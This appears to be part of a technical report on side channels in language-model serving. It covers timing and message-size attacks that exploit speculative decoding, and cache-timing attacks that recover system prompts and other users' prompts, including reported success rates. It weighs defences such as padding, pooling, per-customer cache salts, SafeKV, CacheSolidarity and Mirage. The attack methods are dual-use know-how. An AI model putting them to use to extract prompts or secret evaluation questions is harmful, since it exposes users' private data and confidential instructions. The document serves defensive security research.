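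In a confidential evaluation, the cap can change the result. *Wrong and More Confident* treats answers that hit the output limit as incomplete and impossible to score. If hard questions produce longer reasoning, the cap removes those questions first, and the score measures performance on the easier ones. The two parties can choose the cap beforehand by running the model on public questions of similar difficulty, which reveals nothing about the secret ones. They should agree on how to count answers that the cap cuts off, and publish the cap with the score.

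## Deciding whether to keep speculative decoding

The calculations for fixed-length output assumed that the server generates tokens at a steady pace. With speculative decoding, the pace varies because the main model accepts more of the drafted tokens when the text is predictable. Anyone who can see how many tokens each step produces can tell where the text was predictable, and the pattern is often distinctive enough to identify the question.

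### How predictability sets the pace

In each step, the faster method, or drafter, proposes k tokens. Let q be the probability the drafter gave a proposed token, and p the probability the main model gives it. The main model computes p for all the proposals in a single pass, then goes through them from left to right. As Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, explain, it accepts each token with probability

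min(1, p / q).

When the main model rejects a drafted token, it discards the rest of the draft and supplies a replacement token. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. A step that accepts L drafted tokens therefore produces L + 1 tokens. The main model picks replacements so that every possible answer is as likely as it would be without drafting.

Suppose the next word is either "fever" or "cough". The drafter gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the main model 0.4 and 0.6. The chance that the main model accepts the draft is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities,

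Σ min(p, q) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

If both models were nearly certain of the same word, the overlap would be close to 1. If the chance of acceptance is α at every position, the average number of tokens per step is

1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − α).

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, divide this by 1 + kc to get the speed-up, where c is the drafter's time per token divided by the main model's time per pass. They put c at about 0.125 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter drafter. With that value and k = 3, drafting makes generation 2.5 times as fast for text with α = 0.9, but only 3% faster for text with α = 0.3.

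The number of tokens generated per step also varies widely between real tasks. *AngelSpec* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 295-billion-parameter model from Tencent averaged 5.5 tokens per step on one set of programming exercises but only 3.0 on open-ended chat. An observer who knew only this average could make a good guess at whether a user was doing the exercises or chatting.

The full sequence reveals more. The table shows a nine-token answer generated in four steps with k = 3. The server pads each token to 16 bytes and sends each step's tokens in one message, to which encryption adds 17 bytes.

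| Step | Draft | Text produced | Tokens | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You should rest | You should drink | 3 | 65 bytes |
| 2 | some water today | plenty | 1 | 33 bytes |
| 3 | of water and | of water and rest | 4 | 81 bytes |
| 4 | today and sleep | . | 1 | 33 bytes |

An observer subtracts 17 from each size, divides by 16, and gets 3, 1, 4, 1. If the server sent every token in its own message, the observer would see bursts of 3, 1, 4 and 1 messages, separated by pauses. *NetEcho* recovered the sequence 1, 3, 2, 1 both from bursts of messages on DeepSeek's chat website and from message sizes on its API.

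The type of drafter affects what an observer can learn from the sequence. An n-gram drafter looks for a phrase that has appeared before and copies whatever followed it. Liu and colleagues found that this sometimes produced runs of more than 15 accepted tokens when a model was editing code. A long run therefore suggests that the answer repeats text from the prompt or from earlier in the answer.

### What timing alone revealed

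*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) presented the first timing attacks on speed-up techniques like speculative decoding. In its formal model, encryption hides the text perfectly, and the attacker uses token arrival times to guess a yes-or-no fact about the conversation.

They first ran five techniques, including speculative decoding, on their own server. Simulated users asked for either medical advice or programming help. After about ten messages, the attack identified the right topic 89.5–99.8% of the time, depending on the technique, compared with 50% for guessing.

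Carlini and Nasr then looked for the same effect in commercial services. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long to answer easy requests, such as counting to 100, as hard ones. By April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast. With GPT-3.5, the attack could tell a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers with 94.7% accuracy. Its accuracy on Claude 3 Opus was only 60% at first, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, but rose to 100% once the researchers estimated the number of tokens from each packet's size.

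These tests were easy because the attacker knew the two possible requests in advance. In a more realistic test on the ChatGPT website, the attack distinguished medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy on GPT-4 and 82% on GPT-4o, and picked the right language out of ten almost half the time. The attack used packet sizes as well as times, so the result does not show how well timing alone would work. The test used only 40 questions, each asked 20 times, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise individual questions.

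Attackers also have to keep their training data current. An attack trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. The attack worked on Claude throughout the month.

In the active attack, the attacker controls part of the prompt and can make the victim's device send the prompt repeatedly, but sees only the timing of the replies. A company that builds an application on somebody else's model could be in this position. The prompt contains a secret number, and the attacker adds a question about its first digit. The small drafter always answers "no", while the main model usually answers correctly. If the correct answer is "yes", the main model rejects the draft, so the second token arrives late.

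The attacker's first wording of the question succeeded only 56.2% of the time in revealing whether the guessed digit was right. Carlini and Nasr had GPT-4o rephrase the question over ten rounds, keeping the versions that worked best, and reached 97.2%, or 99.3% with larger models. They write in their abstract that the attack can recover phone and credit card numbers, but this experiment used whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 on an open-source system. It shows that the method can extract a secret digit by digit, but doesn't show that it would work on a 16-digit card number in a commercial service.

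### Identifying questions from tokens per step

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei and colleagues at the University of Toronto used message sizes to count the tokens in each step. They chose 50 medical questions, such as "What causes Shingles?", and recorded up to 30 answers to each. They then tested whether a random forest classifier could identify the question behind a new recording.

The results depended on the drafting technique and on temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

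| Technique | Source of the draft | Main model | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of earlier conversations | Vicuna 7B | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | Llama 2 7B | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases the model generated earlier | TinyLlama 1.1B | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | A small layer added to the main model | Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 24.0% |

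The paper's conclusion reports an accuracy above 90%, but only REST exceeded that at both temperatures. BiLD and LADE exceeded it only at a temperature of 0.3, and EAGLE did not exceed it at either. REST, BiLD and LADE ran as research prototypes. EAGLE's 77.6% is a better guide to a real service because it ran on vLLM with the client more than 1,500 miles away.

In the remote test, a timing attack like Carlini and Nasr's, using only the gaps between packets, reached 14.4%. When Wei and colleagues simulated a busy server, this fell to 6.4%, while the attack using message sizes was unaffected. Message size is therefore the more serious leak when the eavesdropper is far from the server.

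The attack was much more accurate when the attacker knew the exact questions in advance. When the researchers reworded the test questions, accuracy fell to at most 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. In another test, the attacker trained on a general list of 50 common diseases, and an answer counted as correct if it named a disease with symptoms similar to the true one. The attacker succeeded 23–36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. An evaluation with secret questions is closer to these weaker results than one built from a public test set, whose questions an attacker can know in advance.

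Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) support the finding on vLLM. Their attack combined token sizes with signs of which tokens came from speed-up techniques. It predicted private attributes in medical and financial applications with 71–92% accuracy on vLLM and 50–90% on ChatGPT.

REST's drafts also leak information to ordinary users. If several tokens arrive together, the drafted ones must have come from the store, which may hold private conversations. Wei and colleagues acted as a malicious user and prompted the model to continue phrases they had already extracted. They recovered about 35,000 different sequences in 20 minutes and 200,000 in three hours, at more than 25 tokens a second. Padding does not help, because the attacker is the recipient and can decrypt the messages. The simplest remedy is to draft only from public text.

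### Why padding each token fails

Padding every token to the same size hides token lengths but makes the number of tokens easier to infer. Without padding, a 12-byte message might hold one long token or three short ones. If every token is padded to 16 bytes, a 48-byte message always holds three tokens.

Wei and colleagues tested this defence at temperature 0.3. The attack still identified about 80% of the questions with BiLD and 40–50% with LADE. At temperature 1.0, it identified about 30% with BiLD and 20% with LADE. When *NetEcho* used token counts alone on vLLM, with up to three drafted tokens per step, it recognised the topic of 77% of medical and 61% of legal conversations.

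The same method failed on GPT-4o's API, where about 98% of packets held exactly two tokens, so the token counts carried almost no information. Whether or not OpenAI intended this as a defence, it shows that a server can send messages whose size doesn't depend on the pace of generation.

### Hiding the pattern

The server can pad the whole message instead of each token. Wei and colleagues padded every message to 1,024 bytes, which cut the attack's accuracy to 2–4% but multiplied the bytes sent by 230, not counting the fixed wrapping around each message. They chose that size to allow for systems that accept up to 128 tokens per step. A server with k = 3 never produces more than four tokens per step, so 64 bytes is enough if no token is longer than 16 bytes. If each message has 200 bytes of wrapping and an average of 10 bytes of text, padding the text to 64 bytes increases the average message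 from 210 to 264 bytes, or by 26%.

Pooling sends the tokens from several steps together. It adds no data, but text appears less often. At 25 milliseconds per step, pooling 20 steps means one update every half second. Pooling weakens the attack but doesn't stop it, because the total number of tokens from 20 steps still depends on how predictable the text was.

Another option is to send a fixed number of tokens at fixed intervals. Carlini and Nasr proposed sending one token per interval, with an empty message when none is ready and any surplus held back. Using measured response times from GPT-4o, they calculated that sending every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase traffic by 50–300%. Sending every 80 milliseconds would add less than 10% to traffic and delay each token by 4–13 milliseconds. But the 80-millisecond interval limits the user to 12.5 tokens a second, even if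 the server generates them faster.

| Remedy | Effect on the attack | Measured cost | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad whole messages to 1,024 bytes | Accuracy falls to 2–4% | 230 times as many bytes of text | Number and timing of steps |
| Add 0–48 random bytes per message | LADE 66% to 4%, BiLD 49% to 5%, REST 100% to 27% | 5–8 times as many bytes of text | A blurred count, which repetition makes clearer |
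| Pool 20 steps | LADE 65% to 9%, BiLD 49% to 11%, REST 100% to 52% | Updates 20 times less often | Total for each group of steps |
| Send one token every 80 ms | Hides the pattern by design | Under 10% more traffic, 4–13 ms delay per token | Length of the answer |
| Switch speculation off | Removes the pattern | Slower generation | Length of the answer |

The random padding and pooling tests used a temperature of 0.8. An operator worried only about attackers watching the network can pool the tokens from a few steps and send text in fixed-size messages at fixed intervals. This preserves most of the computing time that speculative decoding saves.

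Fixed-length output makes speculation less useful. Two answers padded to 1,024 tokens can still finish at different times, because one that averages 5.5 tokens per step takes about 186 steps and one that averages 3.0 takes about 341. To hide the difference, the server has to hold every answer until the slowest possible one would be ready, which is after 1,024 steps if the main model rejects every draft. Users then wait at least as long as they would without speculation, although the GPU is free sooner for other requests.

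### The cost of switching speculation off

If speculative decoding makes a server s times as fast, switching it off reduces throughput by a fraction 1 − 1/s. Recent measurements of s vary greatly.

| Model and task | Requests at once | Speed-up | Throughput lost by switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 1 | 1.73 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 128 | 1.21 | 17% |
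| Tencent's 295B model, average of six benchmarks | 4–64 | 1.98–2.40 | 49–58% |
| Tencent's 295B model, replayed user traffic | 56–64 | 1.25–1.45 | 20–31% |

The first two rows come from Liu and colleagues and the last two from *AngelSpec*. Speculation helps most when the GPU has spare capacity to check drafts. When the server handles many requests at once, each rejected token takes up capacity that another request could have used. For a coding agent, *AgentSpec* (2026) measured a speed-up of more than 2.5× on a single request, but found speculation slower than ordinary decoding once the server handled more than 32 requests at a time. An operator with a load like that could gain speed by switching speculation off.

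The replayed traffic is the best guide for a large chat service because it includes the mix of requests that real users send. Its speed-up is much smaller than the benchmark average, which mathematics and programming tasks dominate. Individual users can lose more than this if speculation is switched off. Cheng and colleagues report that DeepSeek's newest drafter makes generation 60–85% faster for each user than its previous one, which drafted a single token per step. Switching off speculation would lose both that gain and whatever speed-up the older drafter provided.

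The newest systems also adjust how many drafted tokens they check according to how busy the server is. *AngelSpec* sets a shared limit on checking across requests and gives priority to the drafts most likely to succeed. This makes an eavesdropper's recordings less repeatable, but it may also create a new leak, because the speed of one customer's response depends partly on how predictable other customers' text is. Operators who share a server between customers should test for this leak before relying on such a system.

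### Speculation inside an enclave

Encrypting the enclave's memory does not affect any of these attacks, because none of them requires reading the text. Timing matters more with an enclave, however. It was a weak signal when measured from 1,500 miles away, but the host can measure it without network delays.

Remedies that change only the outgoing messages do not hide the number of steps from the host. Each step begins with commands from the CPU to the GPU, so the host can count the steps by watching this encrypted traffic, even if the enclave pools and pads its output. If the host also knows how many tokens the answer has, it can work out the average number of tokens per step. To prevent this, the server would have to run the same number of steps for every answer, which cancels the savings from speculation. A service that treats its host as an attacker should therefore switch speculation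 off.

The case for turning off speculative decoding is even stronger when two parties who distrust each other run a test. The model's owner normally also supplies the drafter, and could train it to guess wrongly in a pattern that depends on the question. With k = 3, each step can produce one to four tokens, so the number of tokens can carry up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits per step. A hundred steps could leak up to 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of a secret question. The evaluator would not notice from the answers, because the main model corrects every bad draft. Attestation would not reveal the leak either, since it can confirm which drafter the enclave loaded but not how that drafter behaves.

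An evaluator could also deliberately slow speculative decoding, raising the bill for whoever pays for the machine. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, added specially chosen text to prompts so that the main model rejected more drafts. In the worst case, the main model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token, and some attacks made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding.

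In such a test nobody is waiting for an answer, so switching speculation off mainly adds machine time. At the speed-ups in the table, a run that takes one hour with speculation would take about 1.2 to 2.4 hours without it. The parties should agree on the setting before the test, because it can change individual answers. In theory speculation does not change the probability of any answer, but Liu and colleagues found that small rounding differences on the GPU sometimes led to different text, even with the temperature set to zero.

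## Isolating shared key-value caches

Most of the attacks so far require observing the victim's traffic. But if customers share a prefix cache, any of them can use an ordinary account to test guesses about another's prompt, by sending each guess as a prompt and timing the first token of the reply.

### How much time a cache hit saves

Processing one prompt token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated the time for a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100, a GPU that can perform 312 trillion operations per second:

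(2 × 7 × 10⁹) / (312 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.045 milliseconds per token.

If the cache already holds the token, the GPU only has to read about half a megabyte of stored keys and values, which takes about 0.00035 milliseconds.

Longer shared prefixes save more time. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a Qwen model of similar size on an A100 running vLLM. The first token of the answer took 32.8 milliseconds instead of 149.6 when a prompt shared its first 2,119 tokens with an earlier one, and 38.7 milliseconds instead of 104.1 when it shared 1,447. On commercial services, Song and colleagues typically saw differences of several hundred milliseconds, which are easy to detect over the internet.

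The timing gap between cache hits and misses is not always visible. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that it grows with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster GPUs. It nearly disappears on a busy server, because requests wait longer in the queue than the time the cache saves. A model with half a billion parameters showed hardly any gap. The attack therefore works best against large models when the server is quiet.

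### Why guessing piece by piece works

Suppose the victim's prompt is "I have an itchy rash", which has five tokens, and the model's vocabulary contains 152,000 tokens. There are 152,000⁵, or about 8 × 10²⁵, possible prompts of that length. At a million guesses per second, trying them all would take more than two trillion years.

If the server matches prompts one token at a time, the attacker can test "I", then "I have", then "I have an". Each hit confirms everything guessed so far, so the attacker keeps it and moves on to the next token. For a prompt of L tokens and a vocabulary of V, the largest number of guesses is

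V^L for the whole prompt at once, but only L × V token by token.

For the five-token prompt, that is 760,000 guesses. A language model that suggests likely next tokens reduces the number much further. Song and colleagues needed an average of 5.57 guesses per recovered token, which would be about 28 for five tokens.

The number of tokens that must match for a cache hit depends on the serving program. SGLang, a popular alternative to vLLM, can match single tokens. vLLM matches blocks of 16 by default, so a guess produces no hit until all 16 tokens are right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, an attacker with no idea of the text would face 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, possible blocks. Smaller blocks slow the attack but don't stop it. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, requiring matches of at least four tokens cut the share of tokens recovered from 91.5% to 49.0%.

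Large blocks offer little protection when the attacker already knows most of the text. Addagada gives the example of a bank's form that always produces the prompt "Show transactions for account", followed by a number and a month. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, or only 10⁴ to 10⁶ if the attacker knows its branch or issuer. An attacker who only wants to confirm that the bank has just looked up a particular account needs one guess.

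The result of that one guess may be hard to interpret, though, because a hit on one extra block saves only about 0.7 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. Repeating the guess produces a hit whether or not it was right, because the first attempt enters the cache. An attacker can confirm a guess more reliably when a long stretch of known text follows the secret field, because a correct guess then also saves the work of processing that text.

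### The first attacks

Song and colleagues tried to steal system prompts, the confidential instructions that an application puts before every user's message. They built a chatbot on SGLang and attacked it over a local network. They first used the chatbot normally, which loaded the system prompt into the cache, and then sent guesses at the prompt directly to the model server.

A language model trained on other system prompts suggested each next token. The attacker timed each guess alongside a comparison prompt that ended in a rare token, so it would almost certainly miss the cache. With a single timing, the attacker recognised 88% of hits but mistook 10% of misses for hits. Ten timings and a majority vote improved these figures to 99% and 0.3%. Each guess took 20 requests, ten for the guess and ten for the comparison, and each recovered token took about 111 requests in total.

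The attacker also had to remove earlier guesses from the cache. Sending 15 unrelated prompts did this in about 5 seconds. If the attacker cleared the cache before each of the 111 requests, recovering one token would take about nine minutes.

Song and colleagues report a recovery accuracy of 89%, but the attack usually recovered only the opening of a prompt. In attacks on 200 prompts, the 100 most successful recovered an average of 11.6 tokens, and the best recovered 81. The attacker stopped after 80 failed guesses at a token, so a single unusual word could end an attempt.

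System prompts are also easier to steal than another customer's private question. After the cache is cleared, the attacker can reload a chatbot's system prompt by using the chatbot again, but the question returns to the cache only when that customer sends it again.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a victim had uploaded a particular document. They built a summarising application on DeepSeek's API, with all its users sharing the developer's account. The attacker had copies of 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, sent each one once, and took any reply that began within 2 seconds as a sign that the victim had uploaded that document. This identified about 89% of the documents the victim had uploaded and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. An attacker could use this method to find out, for example, that a law firm is studying a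 certain company's accounts, though it reveals no text that the attacker doesn't already have.

A third experiment targeted semantic caches, which store finished answers and reuse them for new questions with similar meanings. The attacker tried to detect whether someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. Five differently worded probes detected 95.4% of such requests, but also gave false positives in 15.2% of cases where the victim had asked about the same person with a different illness.

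The PromptPeek attack, which Guanlong Wu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, uses the order of replies instead of their speed. SGLang can prioritize requests with the longest cache match, so if the attacker sends many guesses together, the reply to the correct one tends to come back first. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) list its success rates as 99% for user inputs, 98% for templates and 95% for whole prompts, using 148–306 requests per token. Song and colleagues note that PromptPeek depends on this scheduling rule, while their own attack works without it.

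InputSnatch, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, targets prompts that follow a known template, like the bank's. According to Addagada, it recovered 62% of disease names but only 13.5% of symptom descriptions under realistic limits on time and requests. A disease name comes from a fairly short list, while people can describe symptoms in many ways. Against semantic caches, its success rate ranged from 43% to 100% across 13 areas of law.

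### Audits of commercial services

Gu and colleagues presented a large audit of commercial APIs at the ICML conference in 2025. Song and colleagues report that the audit found prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers, and cite it as evidence that some caches are shared even across organisations. That count includes every kind of caching, even harmless reuse within one account, so it doesn't by itself establish sharing between customers. Song and colleagues' own survey in August 2024 found faster replies to repeated prompts at 7 of 11 services, but they don't describe sending the repeats from a different account, so it doesn't establish such sharing either.

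To test for sharing, an auditor sends a prompt from one account, sends a prompt with the same beginning from a second account, and compares the second account's waiting times with those for new prompts. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the comparison. It measures the largest gap between two curves,

D = max |F_probe(t) − F_new(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of replies that have begun by time t. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the cache made no difference. Following Gu and colleagues, Fahey counted only p-values below 10⁻⁸ as evidence of caching. Fahey also checked a field in which some providers state how many prompt tokens came from the cache.

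Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' prompts to many model providers. Each prompt contained 4,096 random letters, and the second account's prompt repeated the first 3,891 letters of the first account's. Fahey collected 250 pairs of measurements for each arrangement.

| Provider | Two accounts, contacted directly | Two OpenRouter users, OpenRouter's credentials | Two OpenRouter users, their own credentials |
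|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Sharing: cached tokens reported in every test | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing: p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Some sharing: cached tokens reported in 4.8% of tests | No sharing found |

The providers had separated their customers' caches but treated all of OpenRouter's users as one customer. Song and colleagues' summarising application had the same weakness because all its users shared one account. Any company that resells a model through a single account can create this leak without knowing it.

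The results for direct access are less certain than the table suggests. Fahey's timing test failed to detect OpenAI's caching even within a single account, where OpenAI reported cache hits, so it probably could not have detected sharing between accounts. The evidence that OpenAI keeps the accounts' caches separate is that the second account's replies showed no cached tokens.

When customers share a cache, an attacker can detect a hit from the cached-token field without measuring response times. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked for access to the code, but did not respond after Fahey granted it. The paper reports no fix.

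Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation, while Anthropic recently narrowed its boundary from the organisation to the workspace. Users in the same organisation or workspace may still be able to test guesses about each other's prompts. vLLM does not separate customers' caches by default, which matters to anyone who runs it inside an enclave.

### Separating customers completely

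The strictest defence is to switch off reuse between requests and compute every prompt from scratch. One customer's prompt then cannot affect another's waiting time through the cache, although heavy traffic from one customer can still slow the rest. This adds a lot of computation in long chats, because each new message resends the conversation so far.

Giving each customer a separate cache preserves reuse within that customer's own work. In vLLM, the operator can do this with a cache salt, an extra value that the program mixes into the fingerprint of the first block. Writing H for the hash function, the fingerprints are

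h₀ = H(salt, block 0), h₁ = H(h₀, block 1), h₂ = H(h₁, block 2),

and so on. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing the salt changes them all. Two customers with different salts can send identical prompts without ever matching each other's blocks. The developers added this option after a public vulnerability report, CVE-2025-46570, warned of timing leaks from shared caches.

The guarantee holds only if an attacker can't submit the victim's salt. A username would be a poor salt if customers could fill in the field themselves. Addagada proposes computing the salt from the customer's verified identity and a secret key on the server. This took about 1.3 microseconds longer per request than an ordinary hash.

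If the operator of a confidential service stores that key outside the enclave, a malicious host can compute any customer's salt and test guesses in that customer's cache. To prevent this, the enclave can generate the key itself and never release it. Alternatively, the user's device can choose a long random salt and send it inside the encrypted request, since vLLM accepts a salt with each request. The device has to reuse its salt for later requests to benefit from the cache, and the enclave's published code should show that the server neither logs the salt nor sends it elsewhere.

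A salt doesn't isolate users from each other if they share it, such as when a gateway uses a single salt for all its users. Salts also don't protect semantic caches, because adding different salts to two questions doesn't make them less similar in meaning. A semantic cache needs a separate search index for each customer.

Separate caches also prevent customers from sharing cached blocks for long public instructions. Addagada suggests adding the salt only at the first private block, so that the blocks before it remain shared. With 2,000 tokens of common instructions and 119 private tokens, the server would have to compute 8 blocks instead of 133. Addagada estimates that the first token would arrive after 41.2 milliseconds, preserving about 93% of the time that full sharing saves. Nobody has measured this in practice, and vLLM has no setting for it. Addagada argues that leaving the common blocks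 unsalted reveals nothing to an attacker, but that holds only if the instructions aren't secret. Secret instructions would be open to the attack on system prompts.

### Sharing only part of the text

Three recent systems try to recover more of the lost speed by sharing some text and isolating the rest.

SafeKV, the system in Chu and colleagues' paper, uses the content of a prompt to decide. It treats every new block as private. Fixed rules look for patterns such as phone numbers, a 1-billion-parameter model checks what the rules miss, and the main model examines doubtful cases. The server shares a block only after these checks find nothing sensitive, so the probability that it shares a sensitive one is

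P(leak) = α₁ · α₂ · α₃,

where each α is the share of sensitive blocks reaching that stage that the stage fails to catch. Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV defeated more than 94% of attempts on average. On text that is sensitive only in context, the small model's accuracy fell to about 50%, though a strong main model raised it above 90%.

SafeKV also monitors who reuses each block and makes a block private again if the pattern looks like probing. The trigger is an unusually large number of users per hit in one passage of the paper and an unusually small number in another, so an operator who wants to build this monitor will have to choose one rule.

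CacheSolidarity monitors how customers use the cache, not what their prompts contain. The server records the owner of each block. Suppose the first customer sends a prompt containing the name John Doe, and a second customer sends the same prompt with a different name. The second customer can reuse the blocks before the name, but the server then flags the last shared block. A third customer who tries another name can reuse blocks only up to the flag, so even a correct guess of "John Doe" looks like a cache miss.

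Pennas and colleagues prove that an attacker learns nothing about other customers' blocks except in two cases: when the secret is in the very first block, and when the attacker's first guess is right. Across four collections of prompts, 0.01–1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first block, and a language model guessed the secret on its first try in 1.5–5.0%. These rates are low for an attacker without a target, but one who already suspects that a bank has looked up a particular account needs only the first guess to confirm it. Operators can let the system switch its protection off when heavy load hides the timing gap, but they should leave it on permanently for private data.

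*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with PromptPeek, reuses the cache for matching text anywhere in a prompt, not just at the beginning. It marks sensitive words, cuts the prompt at those words, and shares the longer stretches between them. Because the text before a reused stretch can differ, the server recomputes the 25% of the stretch's tokens that depend most on what came before.

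With CachePrune, the server never shares words marked as sensitive, so an attacker cannot recover them from the cache. When Wu and colleagues gave an attacker all the shared text, the attacker inferred 2.2% of the sensitive words exactly and 6.4% approximately. Any sensitive word the detector misses can leak directly. Reuse also changes the answers slightly. On one set of questions about scientific papers, the quality score fell from 0.30 to 0.28, so an evaluation with CachePrune would not measure quite the same thing as one without it.

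SafeKV and CachePrune are also unsuitable for secret test questions because their detectors mostly look for personal details, such as names, addresses and medical conditions. A question about organic chemistry contains none, so the systems would probably treat it as safe to share. An evaluator using CachePrune would need its strict setting, which marks everything a user writes as sensitive.

### Making hits look like misses

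*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the shared cache but delays replies so that the customer cannot tell a hit from a miss. Someone searching for a secret usually has to try many different continuations of the same text, so the system counts these for each customer and each sensitive prefix. In its main configuration, the server replies normally to the first new continuation and delays its replies from the second onwards.

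Mirage calculates the delay from recent misses. For a prompt of L tokens, it estimates the usual waiting time as a + b · L, where a is the fixed overhead and b the time per token, and adds a margin so that the target τ exceeds about 97% of real misses. If the first token is ready after t seconds, the server delays the whole stream by

max(0, τ − t).

Delaying only the first token would not work, because the tokens generated during the delay would arrive in a burst. Mirage also returns simultaneous replies in random order, which defeats attacks like PromptPeek.

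Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three published attacks on three families of models, using 500 public samples. The attacks' success rates fell to near the level of random guessing. They also calculated that one undelayed guess is correct with probability at most p, where p is the probability of the most likely secret.

That bound doesn't account for what the attacker learns from a wrong guess. If a patient has one of two illnesses, testing a guess of either one reveals which it is, even if the guess is wrong. By the same argument that bounded the leak from two allowed answer lengths, an attacker who sees a single hit-or-miss result can identify the secret with probability at most 2p. This limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a random eight-digit account number and 1 for two equally likely illnesses.

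An attacker with many accounts gets one free guess per account, because each signed-in customer has a separate count. The counts also fade with time, which a patient attacker could exploit. Yan and Zhang expect the server to have removed the victim's text from the cache by then, but Chu and colleagues list DeepSeek as keeping cached text for hours to days. An operator who uses Mirage must also remove the cached-token count from replies and bills, because it would reveal a cache hit despite the delay.

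The published costs of all these defences are hard to compare because each team chose its own models, prompts and point of comparison.

| Defence | Measured against | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | Full reuse of a 10,000-token prompt | First token takes up to 14 times as long | Wu and colleagues |
| Separate caches | Full sharing, Llama 2 with 13B and 70B parameters | First token takes 2–9% and 8–39% longer | Chu and colleagues |
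| Separate caches | Full sharing in long chats, Qwen 235B and DeepSeek-R1 | First token takes 50% and 118% longer | Chu and colleagues |
| SafeKV | The same chats and models | First token takes 12% and 34% longer | Chu and colleagues |
| CacheSolidarity | Full sharing, average of five workloads | Performance within 5–10% | Pennas and colleagues |
| CachePrune | No sharing, three sets of documents | First token arrives 2.4–4.5 times as fast | Wu and colleagues |
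| Mirage | Separate caches | Up to 1.6 times the throughput | Yan and Zhang |

The figures for CachePrune come from a favourable test in which every prompt followed one that differed only in its sensitive words. With real conversations and no privacy filter, the system could reuse 30–50% of the text.

Separate caches are the best choice for most confidential services. They are less efficient than selective sharing, but their protection does not depend on recognising secrets or on how many guesses an attacker gets. Pennas and colleagues agree that full isolation is the only reliable approach where security must be absolute, and say that their own system and SafeKV leave about 3–4% of prompts unprotected.

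### Customers who share an enclave

An enclave does not stop this leak, because the attacker only times replies to their own prompts, and the server inside the enclave still answers faster after a hit. (The processor's own caches are a different mechanism, which leaks memory addresses.)

Attestation helps only if customers know what to check. The published code and settings should show whether the server separates its cache and how it creates the salts. vLLM shares its cache by default, so verifying that the enclave runs a genuine copy of vLLM is not enough on its own to establish that the cache is isolated.

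A malicious host that opens an account is a more dangerous attacker than an ordinary customer. It can hold back other requests so that queueing doesn't hide the timing gap, and it can measure without network delays. It can also reverse the attack by sending a guess first and then timing the enclave's work on the victim's next prompt. If prefill is unusually short, the victim's prompt probably begins with the guess. The attacker's own guesses filling the cache is not a problem in this version, because the attack relies on the guess being cached.

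Separate caches stop both versions of the attack, because the host's guesses never match the victim's blocks. Mirage does not stop the reversed attack. It delays the reply but lets the GPU finish early, and the host can see when encrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU stops. Yan and Zhang assume a trustworthy hypervisor, which a confidential service cannot do.

Even with separate caches, the host can tell when a customer's prompt repeats something that customer sent earlier. Hiding this requires turning off reuse or making every request reuse the same number of tokens.

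### One evaluation with its own cache

A single confidential evaluation has no second customer to send the guesses that the attack needs, so the simplest defense is to start the enclave with an empty cache and accept prompts only from the evaluator. The enclave must also refuse prompts from the model's owner and the host until the run ends. Before anyone else uses the model, the enclave must erase the cache, or each later user must get a new enclave, as in *Attestable Audits*.

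The evaluation can still reuse its own common instructions. Suppose each of 500 questions has 119 tokens and follows the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. With Addagada's figures for a 7-billion-parameter model, prefill without any reuse takes

500 × 149.6 milliseconds ≈ 75 seconds.

If the server computes the instructions once and reuses them for the other 499 questions, it takes

149.6 + 499 × 41.2 milliseconds ≈ 21 seconds.

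Reuse therefore saves 54 seconds over the whole test. With a model that has ten times as many parameters, it might save around nine minutes on the same GPU. If generating the answers takes hours, the parties can switch reuse off with little effect on the total time. Reuse becomes worth keeping when the common text is much longer, such as a set of legal documents that every question refers to.

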